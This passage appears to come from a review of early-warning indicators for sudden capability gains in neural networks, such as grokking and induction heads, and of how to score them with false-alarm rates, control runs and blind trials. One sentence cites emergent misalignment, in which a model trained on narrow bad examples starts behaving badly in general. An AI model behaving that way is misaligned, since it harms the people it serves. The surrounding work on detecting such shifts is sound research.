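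A fixed alarm at step 4,100, chosen with hindsight, would also have preceded all eight transitions, by 1,000 steps on average. But ILDR does carry information about individual runs, since its alarm tended to come earlier in the runs that grokked earlier. Predicting that each network will grok 950 steps after its alarm gives a typical error of 250 steps, compared with about 470 for predicting the average step every time. By this measure ILDR does better than the commutator defect, although eight runs of one recipe are a small sample.

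In single runs on other tasks, the lead ranged from 400 steps for addition to 2,900 for division. It was 14,800 steps for combining permutations of five objects, a task the network grokked at step 20,200. Golwala suggests that harder algebra gives a longer warning, but with one seed per task, this effect is hard to distinguish from the built-in link between lead and run length.

The lead disappeared when the network trained on more data. With half of the table, the alarm and the event came at the same step, and with 40 percent, the alarm was 500 steps late. Golwala attributes this to the shorter delay between the new representation and generalization. The alarm rule also contributes, because it takes its baseline at step 3,000 and the alarm therefore cannot go off before the next measurement at step 3,100. The run with 40 percent of the data grokked at step 3,000.

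Some of the warning time also comes after test accuracy has visibly started to rise. In a trial of early stopping with five seeds, Golwala checked accuracy 200 steps after the alarm. Four of the networks already scored above 30 percent, one of them 99 percent, compared with about 1 percent for guessing. ILDR needs labeled test examples, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly. An alarm set at 10 percent accuracy, for example, might have come almost as early in these runs. It would also have added less overhead, since measuring ILDR every 100 steps added about 41 percent to training.

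Golwala's tests had no dedicated control runs. The closest was an intervention experiment with three seeds, which changed the training settings when the alarm fired. Raising the learning rate or weight decay brought grokking forward by roughly 600 steps on average. Lowering weight decay tenfold delayed it from about step 5,600 to step 16,300, and after a tenfold cut in the learning rate, two of three networks had not grokked by step 20,000. Golwala takes this as suggestive evidence that ILDR tracks a condition underlying generalization. But both settings are already known to affect when grokking happens, and no runs made the same changes at other times. The two networks that had not grokked do show that a very long wait can follow an ILDR alarm if the training settings change.

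### Measures that move too late, or in every run

A quantity can be closely tied to grokking and still give no warning of it. The weight norm controls the waiting time before grokking in the experiments of Truong and colleagues, but in Golwala's eight runs an alarm based on it came 200 to 900 steps after grokking. That alarm required the norm to fall to 75 percent of its value at step 3,000. Its timing depends on the threshold, since a smaller required drop would have triggered it sooner, and on the task, since the same rule gave an alarm 12,600 steps before grokking on the permutation task.

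Golwala also tracked a running average of the gradient, which should reveal a steady direction of learning beneath the noise. Across the eight seeds, its alarm came anywhere from 2,300 steps before grokking to 6,500 steps after it, so a single run could have made it look like the best indicator.

Xu found a similar reversal between tasks. PC1 is the share of the variation in the weights' path that lies along a single direction. It rises while a network memorizes, and Xu expected it to fall before grokking as the weights begin to move in new directions. In one run on the bracket task, PC1 peaked at step 600, 2,300 steps before the network grokked at step 2,900. On the command task, PC1 rose until the networks grokked and kept rising afterwards. The lead on the bracket task also depends on the strict definition of grokking. Under the looser criterion of 95 percent accuracy, that run grokked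 at step 600, the same step at which PC1 peaked.

Another proposed indicator was the effective rank of the weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. A matrix that uses ten directions equally has an effective rank of 10, and one that uses them unequally has a lower effective rank. Several researchers had seen effective rank fall around grokking, which raised the possibility that the fall causes generalization and could warn of it. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested the order of these events in 29 transformers that grokked modular addition and seven that did not.

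The compression lagged behind test accuracy, with rank falling fastest about 900 steps after accuracy reached 95 percent. The fall began about 1,900 steps before that point, but in 28 of 29 runs accuracy had already passed 10 percent by then. In 15 simpler networks without attention, compression started an average of about 6,400 steps after grokking. Rank eventually separated the transformers that grokked, where it fell by about 60 percent, from the others, where it fell by 15 to 23 percent, but by then test accuracy had separated them too. Limiting the rank from the start didn't reliably make grokking happen earlier, so Mehendale and Chopra regard compression as a signature of grokking, not its cause.

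The same study shows most clearly why indicators need controls. The general solution to modular addition relies on waves, so one can measure how close the network's weights are to pure waves. This measure, called the Fourier inverse participation ratio, is 0.5 for a single wave and 0.02 to 0.03 for weights without structure. An alarm went off when the ratio rose three standard deviations above its average over the first 2,500 steps. The alarm came before grokking in all 14 of the tested transformers that grokked, with a median lead of about 7,600 steps.

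The alarm also went off in all seven transformers that did not grok. Some of them might have grokked with more training, since training stopped at step 25,000 and test accuracy in a few had risen to about 10 percent. But the alarm also went off in all five simpler networks trained on random labels, which had no rule to discover. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the measure tracks general training progress and doesn't signal an approaching transition.

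The team tried 63 combinations of measure, baseline period and threshold on the simpler networks. Only one gave an early alarm in all 15 networks that grokked and no alarm in the five with random labels. It used the size of the gradient and a baseline of 5,000 steps. With a baseline of 2,500 steps, the same measure and threshold gave false alarms in all five random-label networks. With 63 combinations and only five controls, one could easily succeed by chance, and the team calls the result exploratory.

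### Losses that move together

The indicators proposed so far measure the whole network or its representation of a known task. Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, start from the losses on individual examples. A new ability should affect many examples at once. The losses on those examples may begin to fluctuate together before they fall, because the parameters have started to move in a direction that affects all of them but have not yet moved far.

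To measure this, one chooses a fixed set of examples, called the probe set, and records the loss on each of them at regular intervals. Over a sliding window of recent measurements, one then computes how strongly each pair of losses varies together:

$$C_{ij}=\overline{\ell_i\,\ell_j}-\overline{\ell_i}\;\overline{\ell_j}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and the bars are averages over the window. The eigenvalues $e_1,\dots,e_n$ of this table give the amount of variation in each independent pattern of joint movement. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of these eigenvalues, so it is high when one pattern dominates. A companion measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many patterns are active:

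$$\text{heat capacity}=\frac1n\sum_k(e_k-\bar e)^2,\qquad \text{participation ratio}=\frac{\left(\sum_k e_k\right)^2}{\sum_k e_k^2}$$

Suppose the probe set has four examples and each loss has a variance of 1. If the losses fluctuate independently, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the heat capacity is 0.75 and the participation ratio is about 2.3. If all four losses are perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so the heat capacity is 3 and the participation ratio is 1. The average loss could be the same in all three cases.

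Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions through critical slowing down. The proof covers only such transitions, and the evidence that grokking is second-order is mixed. They also tested the heat capacity on simplified linear networks, induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. The method needs only the model's losses on the probe set, so it takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the mechanism.

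According to Howe, however, the study reports no lead times, false-alarm rate or comparison with simpler indicators. He had reason to be wary, because the grokking indicator that had misled him was also a spectral probe. It showed a lead of 34,200 steps, but then raised false alarms on new runs in which the network could not generalize.

The formula suggests two kinds of false alarm to test for. The first could come from larger fluctuations. If every loss starts to swing twice as widely, for example after an increase in the learning rate, but the pattern stays the same, each entry in the table grows fourfold and the heat capacity grows sixteenfold. The participation ratio would not change. The second could come from a model that is improving gradually on everything. If all its losses fall steadily during the window, they vary together, and the heat capacity rises as if an abrupt change were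 coming, unless one first subtracts the trend.

### The examples that nobody chose

The heat capacity also depends on which examples are in the probe set. If none contains repeated text, a model can form induction heads without much effect on any of the losses, and the indicator will not register the change. The choice of examples hardly matters in modular arithmetic, because they all exercise the same rule and a small random sample is enough. But a language model learns thousands of different things, so a random sample may contain few examples of any particular one.

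The heat capacity can barely change when a new ability affects only a few examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples whose losses each have a variance of 1 and are otherwise independent. An ability that makes half of the losses move in lockstep raises the heat capacity from 0 to about 250, while one that affects only five raises it to 0.02. In practice, the heat capacity wouldn't start from 0, because a table estimated from a limited number of measurements shows some joint movement by chance. With 100 independent measurements, this background would be about 1,000/100, or 10, so the ability that affects five examples would raise it by 0.2 percent.

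A developer can make the indicator more sensitive to an ability that seems dangerous, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, by adding more examples of it. However, the developer has to have thought of that ability beforehand. Once such examples exist, the heat capacity also has to be a better indicator than the model's probability of answering them correctly.

Other indicators have the same problem in different forms. ILDR needs examples labeled by class, so it can only track a task that someone has already defined. Howe's alarm for induction heads works by detecting the previous-token head, and most abilities have no known precursor of that kind. Xu's commutator defect needs no chosen examples because it uses random batches of training data. But each batch mixes everything the model is learning, so an ability that depends on a small share of the data would contribute little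 to the defect. Each of Xu's networks was learning a single task, and the defect has not yet been tested on a model that learns many abilities at once.

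## How are warning time and false alarms measured?

Most proposed indicators came with a finding such as "it rose before grokking in every run". Such a finding doesn't specify how early the indicator rose, what counted as grokking, or how often the indicator also rose in runs that never grokked. Howe wrote scoring rules that settle all three points and also make other studies easier to compare.

### Events, alarms and leads

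An event needs an absolute criterion, such as 95 percent test accuracy. Howe first used a relative one, the moment when a run reached half of its own highest score, and it failed twice. In one family of public language models, a stray value late in training raised the maximum and made the criterion invalid. A relative criterion also records an event in runs that never gain the ability, because even those runs have a highest score and will pass half of it at some point.

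The criterion should also hold for several measurements in a row. In three of the transformers Mehendale and Chopra trained, test accuracy briefly reached 10 percent at step 500, thousands of steps before the real rise. Dating the event by that first crossing would place it far too early and make a useful alarm at step 5,000 look late.

The criterion can also concern either the model's behavior or its internals, and the two can give different results. Aoyama and colleagues found that a model could have strong induction heads by two internal scores and still do poorly on a behavioral test of the same skill. If the purpose is to warn of what a model can do, the event should be defined by the model's behavior.

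Under Howe's rules, an indicator may raise one alarm per run, using only information from the run up to that point. An alarm after the event is given no lead time, and a run with an event but no alarm is a miss. The hit rate is the share of runs with an event where the alarm came before the event, and the false-alarm rate is the share of runs without an event that had an alarm.

These two rates should be reported together, because an alarm at step 1 of every run would have a perfect hit rate and the longest possible lead. The false alarm rate also depends on how many measurements each control run includes. If an indicator has a 1 percent chance of crossing its threshold by accident at each measurement, it will raise a false alarm in 11 percent of runs with 12 measurements and in 70 percent of runs with 120. Controls should therefore last as long as the other runs and be measured as often.

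Hits and false alarms must also be counted at the same threshold. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) followed 95 runs on modular addition, 51 of which generalized. One measure was the share of the network's number representation that its eight strongest frequencies account for. Every run that generalized had first passed 0.45 on this measure or a low threshold on a second one, and no run passed 0.8 without generalizing. Howe concludes that structure precedes and predicts generalization in all 95 runs. But 0.45 and 0.8 are different thresholds, and at least one stalled run stood at 0.54 when its training budget ran out, so an alarm set at 0.45 would have gone off in that run.

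### A residual that ranks runs well

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) tests one of the few grokking indicators with a published hit rate, false-alarm rate and lead time. The indicator measures how irregularly a model's confidence in the right answers is changing.

Every two steps, the program records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples. It summarizes these 100 numbers by 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. For each window of 500 steps, it then fits a linear rule that predicts the next summary from the preceding ones. Finally, it starts the rule at the beginning of the window, lets it run and compares the result with what the model actually did:

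$$\text{residual}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\text{actual}_t-\text{predicted}_t\rVert^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\text{actual}_t\rVert^2}}$$

Suppose we track a single number that goes −4, −2, −1, −0.5. The rule "halve it each time" reproduces the sequence exactly, so the residual is 0. If the sequence is instead −4, −2, −1, −3, the best rule multiplies by about 0.62 each time and ends at −0.95 instead of −3, which gives a residual of 0.40. The residual stays low during a steady drift or a regular oscillation and rises when the pattern changes.

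The team trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 for up to 6,000 steps. The alarm went off when the residual exceeded ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. The team chose this rule by rough heuristic and did not tune it. The test used new seeds, with five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. The team left out the runs with the strongest weight decay, which generalized early.

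The residual ranked these runs well, with an AUROC of 0.93. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen run that did not grok. Five runs of one kind and twelve of the other make 60 pairs, and the residual ordered 56 of them correctly.

The alarms did much worse. Four of the five grokking runs had an alarm in time, and in the fifth it came more than 200 steps after the network had grokked. Six of the twelve other runs had a false alarm. Apart from the late one, the rule therefore raised ten alarms, of which four were right. The team also reports a looser and a stricter rule:

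| Alarm rule | Alarm before grokking | False alarms | Median lead | Share of these alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One window above 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps | 31 percent |
| Two windows in a row above 10 times baseline | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps | 40 percent |
| One window above 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported | 40 percent |

The 0.93 can't have been calculated from the same hits and false alarms as this table, because a ranking that produced these three rows could score at most 0.80. The 0.93 and the table probably differ because a ranking of whole runs counts a high residual even if it came too late for a warning, whereas the hit rate doesn't.

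The lead of 1,068 steps is the median over the four timely alarms. Including the late alarm lowers the median to 574 steps. Averaging over only the timely alarms makes an indicator look better because it leaves out the late ones.

These figures are uncertain because there were so few runs. Wang and colleagues give 95 percent intervals of 28 to 99.5 percent for the hit rate and 21 to 79 percent for the false-alarm rate. On an earlier group of seeds, with five grokking runs and eleven others, the same rule raised no alarms. Across both groups, it gave timely warning in four of the ten grokking runs and false alarms in six of the 23 others.

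An alarm based only on weight decay and step count would have done better. Runs with a weight decay of 1 grokked at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361 steps, and the runs that did not grok had less weight decay or none. An alarm at step 2,330 in every run with a weight decay of 1, and in no others, would have had the same average lead, caught nearly all the grokking runs and raised no false alarms. Choosing that step requires knowing roughly when these runs grok, which a few pilot runs would show.

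The same study also includes the opposite case, in which a measure ranked runs even better but raised no alarms. On an overlapping set of 22 runs, the total weight norm had an AUROC of 0.98. The highest residual in each run scored 0.41, worse than chance, partly because the residual tended to peak higher in runs without weight decay. The team then set a threshold for each measure on one group of seeds, aiming for 50 percent false alarms, and applied it to another group. The residual gave timely warning in three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps, while the weight norm never crossed its threshold.

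The residual seems to be higher when the network is easier to disturb. When the team added 1 percent random noise to the weights, accuracy over the next 1,000 steps differed from the undisturbed run by an average of 9 points in high-residual windows and 3 points in low-residual windows. This is close to the perturbation test suggested by the theory of critical slowing down, but it measures how much the noise affected the network rather than how slowly the network recovered. The averages come from four runs in high-residual windows and five in low-residual windows.

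### What is an alarm worth when transitions are rare?

In the test by Wang and colleagues, 5 of 17 runs grokked, so even an alarm in every run would have been right 29 percent of the time. The share of alarms that are right depends on this base rate, $b$, as well as on the hit rate $h$ and the false-alarm rate $f$:

$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{h\,b}{h\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

If 1 percent of 10,000 runs had a transition, the rule, with its hit rate of 80 percent, would give timely warning in 80 of those 100 runs. With its false-alarm rate of 50 percent, it would also go off in 4,950 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of the 5,030 alarms, or 1.6 percent, would be correct. The other two rules in the table would do no better.

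Lowering the false-alarm rate to 5 percent raises the share of alarms that are right to 14 percent. For half of the alarms to be right, the rate has to be about 0.8 percent. The 1 percent base rate is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a false-alarm rate that sounds low may be too high. Treating the false-alarm rate as the chance that an alarm is wrong is the prosecutor's fallacy.

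### What kinds of control run are there?

A false-alarm rate also depends on which runs serve as controls. The easiest controls to obtain are runs that had not gained the ability when training stopped, like those of Wang and colleagues. Some of their networks without weight decay generalized when training continued, but only after step 500,000. As with the high-norm runs described earlier, an alarm in such a run may be early rather than false, so Howe scores these runs separately.

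Other controls learn the wrong structure. In the modular addition experiments above, Howe divided the training examples into groups and added a loss term that made the network represent the members of a group alike. When the examples in each group had the same sum, matching the task, 22 of 30 runs generalized within 50,000 epochs. When the groups were random, none of 20 did. A network trained with random groups is under as much pressure to organize its representations as one that groks, so it is a demanding test of any indicator that responds to organization.

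It can be hard to tell beforehand whether a wrong structure will block the ability. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) grouped the examples by the difference between the two numbers instead of the sum, and 14 of 15 runs still generalized, probably because subtraction uses the same waves as addition. He then grouped them by size, putting together pairs such as 41 + 73 and 48 + 79. Only one of 15 runs generalized, but several others had substantial test accuracy by the end. He describes the block as pushing the transition far beyond the training budget, so even these controls may just be slow to generalize.

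Networks trained on random labels cannot grok, because there is no rule to find. But they also differ in other ways from networks that do. In Mehendale and Chopra's experiments, the random-label networks finished with 84 percent accuracy on their training examples, while comparable networks that grokked had reached about 98 percent by step 8,000. An indicator could separate the two groups just by reflecting how well a network fits its training data.

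In his blocked runs for induction heads, Howe made the ability impossible by removing either the repeated text or the second layer. He also built a trap, a control in which the usual precursor appears for an unrelated reason but the ability cannot form.

### The same ranking, with very different leads

Howe trained 30 transformers to continue repetitions. The event was a copy advantage of at least 2 nats at two successive evaluations. At 2 nats, repetition makes the right continuation about seven times as probable. The event occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a first-layer head reached a score of 0.10 for attending to the previous token.

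Howe compared this alarm with a simple one that goes off when the training loss falls below a threshold. He chose the threshold with hindsight, to make the loss alarm perform as well as possible. For both alarms, the order in which the 30 runs set off the alarm was almost exactly the order in which they reached the event, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect agreement. The previous-token alarm came a median of 975 steps before the event, which is about 15 percent of the steps from the start of training to the event. The loss alarm came a median of 50 steps before the event, and in at least one run it came 25 steps after.

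The loss ranks the runs so well because it falls when the model starts to copy. An alarm that goes off at the moment of each event would have a rank correlation of 1 and no lead. Before the runs existed, Howe had recorded rank correlation as his only measure for this comparison. He reports that this was a mistake and now requires both the correlation and the lead.

A third possible alarm, which goes off at step 5,600 in every run, fails in the opposite way. The events fell within a fairly narrow range, so this alarm would have preceded all 30, probably by about 900 steps in the median run. But it would not help predict which runs will be early or late, and it would go off in all 15 controls.

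The previous-token alarm went off in none of the controls. In the ten runs without repetition, the score never rose above 0.061. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in these runs and cause false alarms. It didn't form because each word in the artificial language depended only on the word before it, so a model could learn to predict the next word from the current word alone. Looking back one further word helped only when there was repetition to copy. The controls were therefore an easier test for false alarms than he had intended.

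### A trap for the alarm

Howe next built a language in which looking at the previous word helps even when nothing repeats. The likely next word depended on the last two words, much as "bank" leads to "account" after "savings" but to "erosion" after "river". The previous-token head should therefore form in every run, including runs where the model can't learn to copy.

It formed in all 10 blocked runs, and the alarm went off in each of them, between steps 650 and 4,400. An indicator with no false alarms in one language therefore gave a false alarm in every blocked run in another. A weak early sign of copying in the model's behavior, used on its own, also gave brief false alarms in two of the ten runs that later learned to copy.

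The fix was to require both signals at the same evaluation, a condition Howe had set before the test. This combined alarm went off in none of the ten blocked runs in either language. In the ten trap-language runs that learned to copy, it put the events in perfect order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

Part of this success follows from the indicator's design. A model trained without repetition is unlikely to start copying, so requiring a sign of copying should remove most false alarms in blocked runs. This requirement also makes the indicator a partial test of the ability itself. The long lead is more informative because it means the two signals appeared together well before the model could copy reliably.

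### Where every alarm rule failed

Howe had developed his scoring rules on 466 earlier grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on handwritten digits. Among rules that raised an alarm in at most 5 percent of the controls, he looked for the one with the longest lead. On the digits, a rule that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60 percent of the delay before generalization. It raised no false alarms in the controls that had learned the wrong structure.

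On the arithmetic runs, no rule met the 5 percent cap on false alarms. The controls included networks that had built a good deal of internal structure but couldn't generalize, and their measurements showed more apparent progress than those of successful runs before the event. To avoid false alarms on these controls, the threshold must be higher than any value they reach, and the successful runs don't cross that threshold in time.

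Researchers tested most of the indicators in the previous section on modular arithmetic with few or no controls. Howe's failure suggests that the choice of controls accounts for much of the other indicators' apparent success, though a better measurement could still succeed on that task.

He also found that a cap on the false-alarm rate means little with few controls. One of his fits had a single control on one side of the split between training and test runs, and the resulting threshold was useless. He now requires at least five on each side. Even with five controls, one false alarm is a rate of 20 percent, so a 5 percent cap allows none.

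### How many quiet controls are enough?

Seeing no false alarms doesn't show that the rate is zero. Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work out what such a result can rule out. If the true rate is $\pi$, the chance of no false alarms in $n$ independent runs is $(1-\pi)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

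$$(1-\pi)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval.

| Control runs, none with an alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 33 | 8.7 percent |
| 59 | Just under 5 percent |
| 299 | Just under 1 percent |

Thus, even if none of the five control runs that Howe sets as a minimum has a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly half. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent takes 59 control runs with no false alarms, or 93 with one. Showing that it is below 1 percent, roughly the rate needed in the example above for half of the alarms to be right, takes 299 with none.

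An indicator with a true false-alarm rate of 2 percent has only a 30 percent chance of passing this test, which requires 59 runs without an alarm, so an experimenter who hopes to confirm a rate below 5 percent should plan for more runs. Small models can be trained quickly enough to make this practical. Howe trained his 95 modular addition runs in about 5.5 hours on one consumer graphics card, and at that speed 299 runs would take about 17 hours.

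### Why shouldn't different controls be pooled?

Howe reports no false alarms in any of his 33 blocked runs, including those he added for his blind tests, when he uses the right alarm for each language. For 33 runs, the formula gives a highest plausible false-alarm rate of 8.7 percent, but it assumes that every run has the same chance of a false alarm. That may not hold here, because his controls include one-layer models, languages without repetition and the trap language. For the ten trap runs alone, the highest plausible rate is still 26 percent.

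A pooled false-alarm rate can be misleading because it changes with the mix of controls, even when the alarm is the same. The simple previous-token alarm went off in all ten trap runs and in none of the other 23 controls, for a pooled rate of 30 percent. If Howe had trained another 67 controls without a trap and the alarm had not gone off in any of them, the rate would have been 10 percent. Without the trap runs, it would have been zero.

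Pooling can also make an unrelated difference between the groups look like a warning. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), a measure called $D$ separated networks that grokked from those that did not, 100 to 200 epochs before test accuracy rose. The control group included every run that failed to generalize within the training budget, across all available network widths. If narrow networks fail more often than wide ones, part of the gap in $D$ may come from width. Some of the controls may also have generalized with more training. Comparing successes and failures at the same width would remove the effect of width, and training the failures for longer would reduce the number of slow runs counted as controls.

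Reporting a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of control avoids these problems. The highest rate is the safest guide when nobody knows which kind a new run will resemble. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent for each of the six kinds described here would take at least 354 quiet runs, or about 20 hours at the speed of Howe's addition experiments. Thinking of the right controls is harder. Howe's first two attempts at a trap language failed, one because the models couldn't learn the language and the other because the language was so rich that they didn't learn to copy within the budget.

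## How would a blind trial be run, and what have the first ones found?

Anyone who builds an early-warning indicator makes dozens of small choices, such as where to set the threshold and how long the baseline should be. People who already know how the training runs ended tend to choose whatever fits those runs, often without noticing. In Mehendale and Chopra's search, one of 63 combinations looked perfect against five controls. A blind trial guards against this kind of fitting by hiding the outcomes until every choice is final.

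### Who must not know what

A full blind trial needs three separate parties. The trainers produce the runs and know which ones they blocked. The indicator builders see each log only up to the current step, as they would if the model were still training, so they don't know whether a run is blocked or when it will end. The scorer holds the list of blocked runs and compares the alarms with it only once, because builders who could see their score, adjust a threshold and try again would gradually tune their indicators to the hidden runs.

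Even with the list hidden, the logs contain other clues, such as their length. Howe stopped his modular addition runs 3,000 epochs after test accuracy had settled at 99 percent, or at epoch 50,000 if it never did. A log from that study that ends at epoch 28,000 must therefore come from a network that generalized. Trainers can remove this clue by running every model for the same number of steps.

Training settings, or hyperparameters, can also reveal which runs will show the transition. In the test by Wang and colleagues, knowing the weight decay was almost enough to tell which networks would grok. Using different training examples for the blocked runs than for the others also reveals which runs are blocked.

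Traces of the blocking itself are harder to remove. Howe's extra loss term, which made networks represent groups of examples alike, increased the weight norm two- to threefold and made each epoch take about 1.5 times as long, so someone could identify the altered runs from a log's timestamps alone. With the random groups, the term at full strength also delayed memorization from a few hundred epochs to more than 10,000.

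The best remedy is to alter both sets of runs in the same way and vary only the content of the alteration. Howe came close to this when he compared random groups with groups based on the difference between the two numbers, using the same extra term, strengths and group sizes for both. Nearly all the networks with difference groups still generalized. An indicator that responds only to the extra term would go off in both sets of runs, and the false alarms would expose it.

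### How earthquake forecasters did it

Seismologists had the same problem with hindsight. In *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018) point out that modelers who test a forecast on past earthquakes may, consciously or not, have built features of those earthquakes into it. The Collaboratory, an international project that began in California in 2007, tests forecasts on earthquakes that haven't happened yet. Participants agree beforehand on the region, magnitudes, data source and scoring. They then submit either a fully specified forecast or source code that a testing center installs and runs automatically.

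The tests changed some expectations about which information is useful. In California, models based on the locations of past earthquakes, including many small ones, predicted moderate and strong earthquakes better than many models based on faults or tectonics. In a pilot study of ground shaking in Italy, some newer models used more data than older ones of the same form but did no better.

*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) scored 51,625 next-day forecasts that the project's computers had issued between 2007 and 2018. Under a test that allows for clustering, 20 of the 21 models in the main group were consistent with the total number of earthquakes. But every available model underestimated the number of earthquakes on the days when four major sequences struck. An indicator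 of capability transitions could likewise get the average timing right but give no warning of an unusual run.

Protein scientists go further and hide the entrants' names from the judges. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues recount in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that their field's blind contest began in 1994, after suspicions that some reported successes involved proteins whose structure the predictors already knew. In 2020 an anonymous entrant, DeepMind's AlphaFold2, did so well that an assessor suspected it had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues then tried the entrant's model on measurements of a protein whose structure their own laboratory had failed to solve for almost a decade, and it let them solve the structure.

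### From an alarm to an interval

An alarm is easier to score if it predicts when the event will occur. Howe turned his previous-token alarm for induction heads into a forecast that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. He set the interval's width using split-conformal prediction, which doesn't assume a particular distribution of errors.

The method sets aside $n$ finished runs for calibration. For each of them, one calculates how far the event fell from the forecast, here the alarm step plus 975. One then sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

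$$k=\big\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\big\rceil$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the desired coverage, the share of future events that should fall inside the interval, and the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for a new run extends that far on either side of its forecast.

Howe calibrated on 15 runs and wanted 90 percent coverage, so $k$ is 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, rounded up to 15, which means the method takes the largest of the 15 errors. The resulting intervals were about 300 steps wide, or 150 steps on either side.

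*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof that this works. If the new run comes from the same recipe as the other 15, its error is equally likely to take any of the 16 places in the combined ranking. It falls outside the interval only when it is the largest, which happens one time in 16, so the coverage is 15/16, or about 94 percent.

This figure is an average over many possible calibration sets. If the 15 runs are unusually alike, the interval will be too narrow, and nobody can tell from those runs alone. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of the true coverage, which implies that about one set of 15 calibration runs in five has a true coverage below 90 percent, and one in twenty has less than 82 percent.

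The guarantee also requires the runs to be exchangeable, as *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) notes. This means that shuffling the calibration runs and the new run would not change their joint probabilities. Runs that differ only in their seed meet this condition, but the guarantee no longer applies once a developer changes the model or the data.

When Howe applied the intervals to his other 15 runs with the same recipe, all 15 events fell inside them. He doesn't count this as a blind test. Intervals built around the training-loss alarm also worked, despite its very short lead, so readers can learn little about an indicator from good coverage unless researchers also report the lead time.

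### Howe's two blind tests

For the blind tests, Howe recorded the whole rule, including the alarm threshold and both ends of the interval, before starting any test runs. He then scored each set of runs once. The first test used a wider model and less repeated text. The second used the original model and a new artificial language, with a different table of which word tends to follow which.

| | First blind test | Second blind test |
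|---|---|---|
| What changed | Model width from 256 to 320; repetition density from 0.75 to 0.6 | The language |
| Alarm before the event | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Event inside the interval | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Median lead | 1,012 steps | About 988 steps |
| Rank correlation of alarm and event | 0.988 | 0.952 |
| False alarms in blocked runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Howe had thought the fixed interval was the part most likely to fail, because calibrations from his earlier grokking experiments had not carried over from one task to another. For the first test, he had required at least seven of ten events to fall inside the interval.

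By the ranking argument, if the changes had made no difference, all ten events would fall inside the interval 60 percent of the time, and at least nine would do so 85 percent of the time. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the general formula. Both results are therefore typical of an interval that still works. The guarantee didn't cover these runs because the recipes had changed, so only a test could show whether the interval still worked.

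Ten runs, however, are too few to measure coverage precisely. An interval that covers only 60 percent of events would still meet a threshold of seven out of ten 38 percent of the time. The score of nine out of ten is compatible with true coverage as low as 55 percent.

The evidence on false alarms is much weaker, because three control runs without an alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 63 percent. These controls were also easy. In the trap language, which Howe built later, the same alarm went off in every blocked run.

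"Blind" also has a limited meaning here, because Howe trained the models, built the rule and did the scoring himself. He fixed every constant before the runs existed, so neither their outcomes nor clues such as run length could influence the rule. An outside scorer would have helped guard against a different problem, the freedom to choose which tests to run and which to report. Howe later replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one and tested that blind as well, on a third recipe.

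### An indicator that detected the intervention

The same procedure showed that Howe's spectral probe for grokking failed. The probe had a lead of 34,200 steps on his existing runs, and that result had passed validation. It also needed no labeled examples, which would have made it far more practical than an indicator designed for one known task.

Howe then registered a confirmation test and trained new runs. The probe gave false alarms in the new controls. When he looked at individual runs, he found that it had largely been detecting his own intervention in the training.

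His collection of 466 runs made this mistake easy. It included many networks whose training he had altered by adding loss terms or holding the weight norm fixed, which changed the time of generalization by a factor of up to about 100. A measurement that merely recognizes an altered network can therefore appear to predict when networks generalize. Testing on held-out runs from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same association exists there.

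The registered tests had mixed results. The alarm for handwritten digits passed, giving a lead of 18,000 steps on new runs against a registered minimum of 5,200. It had given 10,400 steps on the earlier held-out runs. Some of the new runs fixed the weight norm at a value that earlier runs hadn't used.

Before the experiments, Howe also listed "kill criteria", results that would make him abandon a claim. Four of these results occurred, including the failure of the spectral probe, and he reports them all. Reporting them makes his successes more believable, although readers still rely on him for the list of what he tried.

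### What does a public commit prove?

Howe registered his plans as commits, which are dated snapshots of files in a public code repository. Anyone can check that the thresholds in a commit match those in the final paper. But a commit can't rule out that test runs already existed on his computer when he made it. Howe acknowledges that he had no third party to register the plans.

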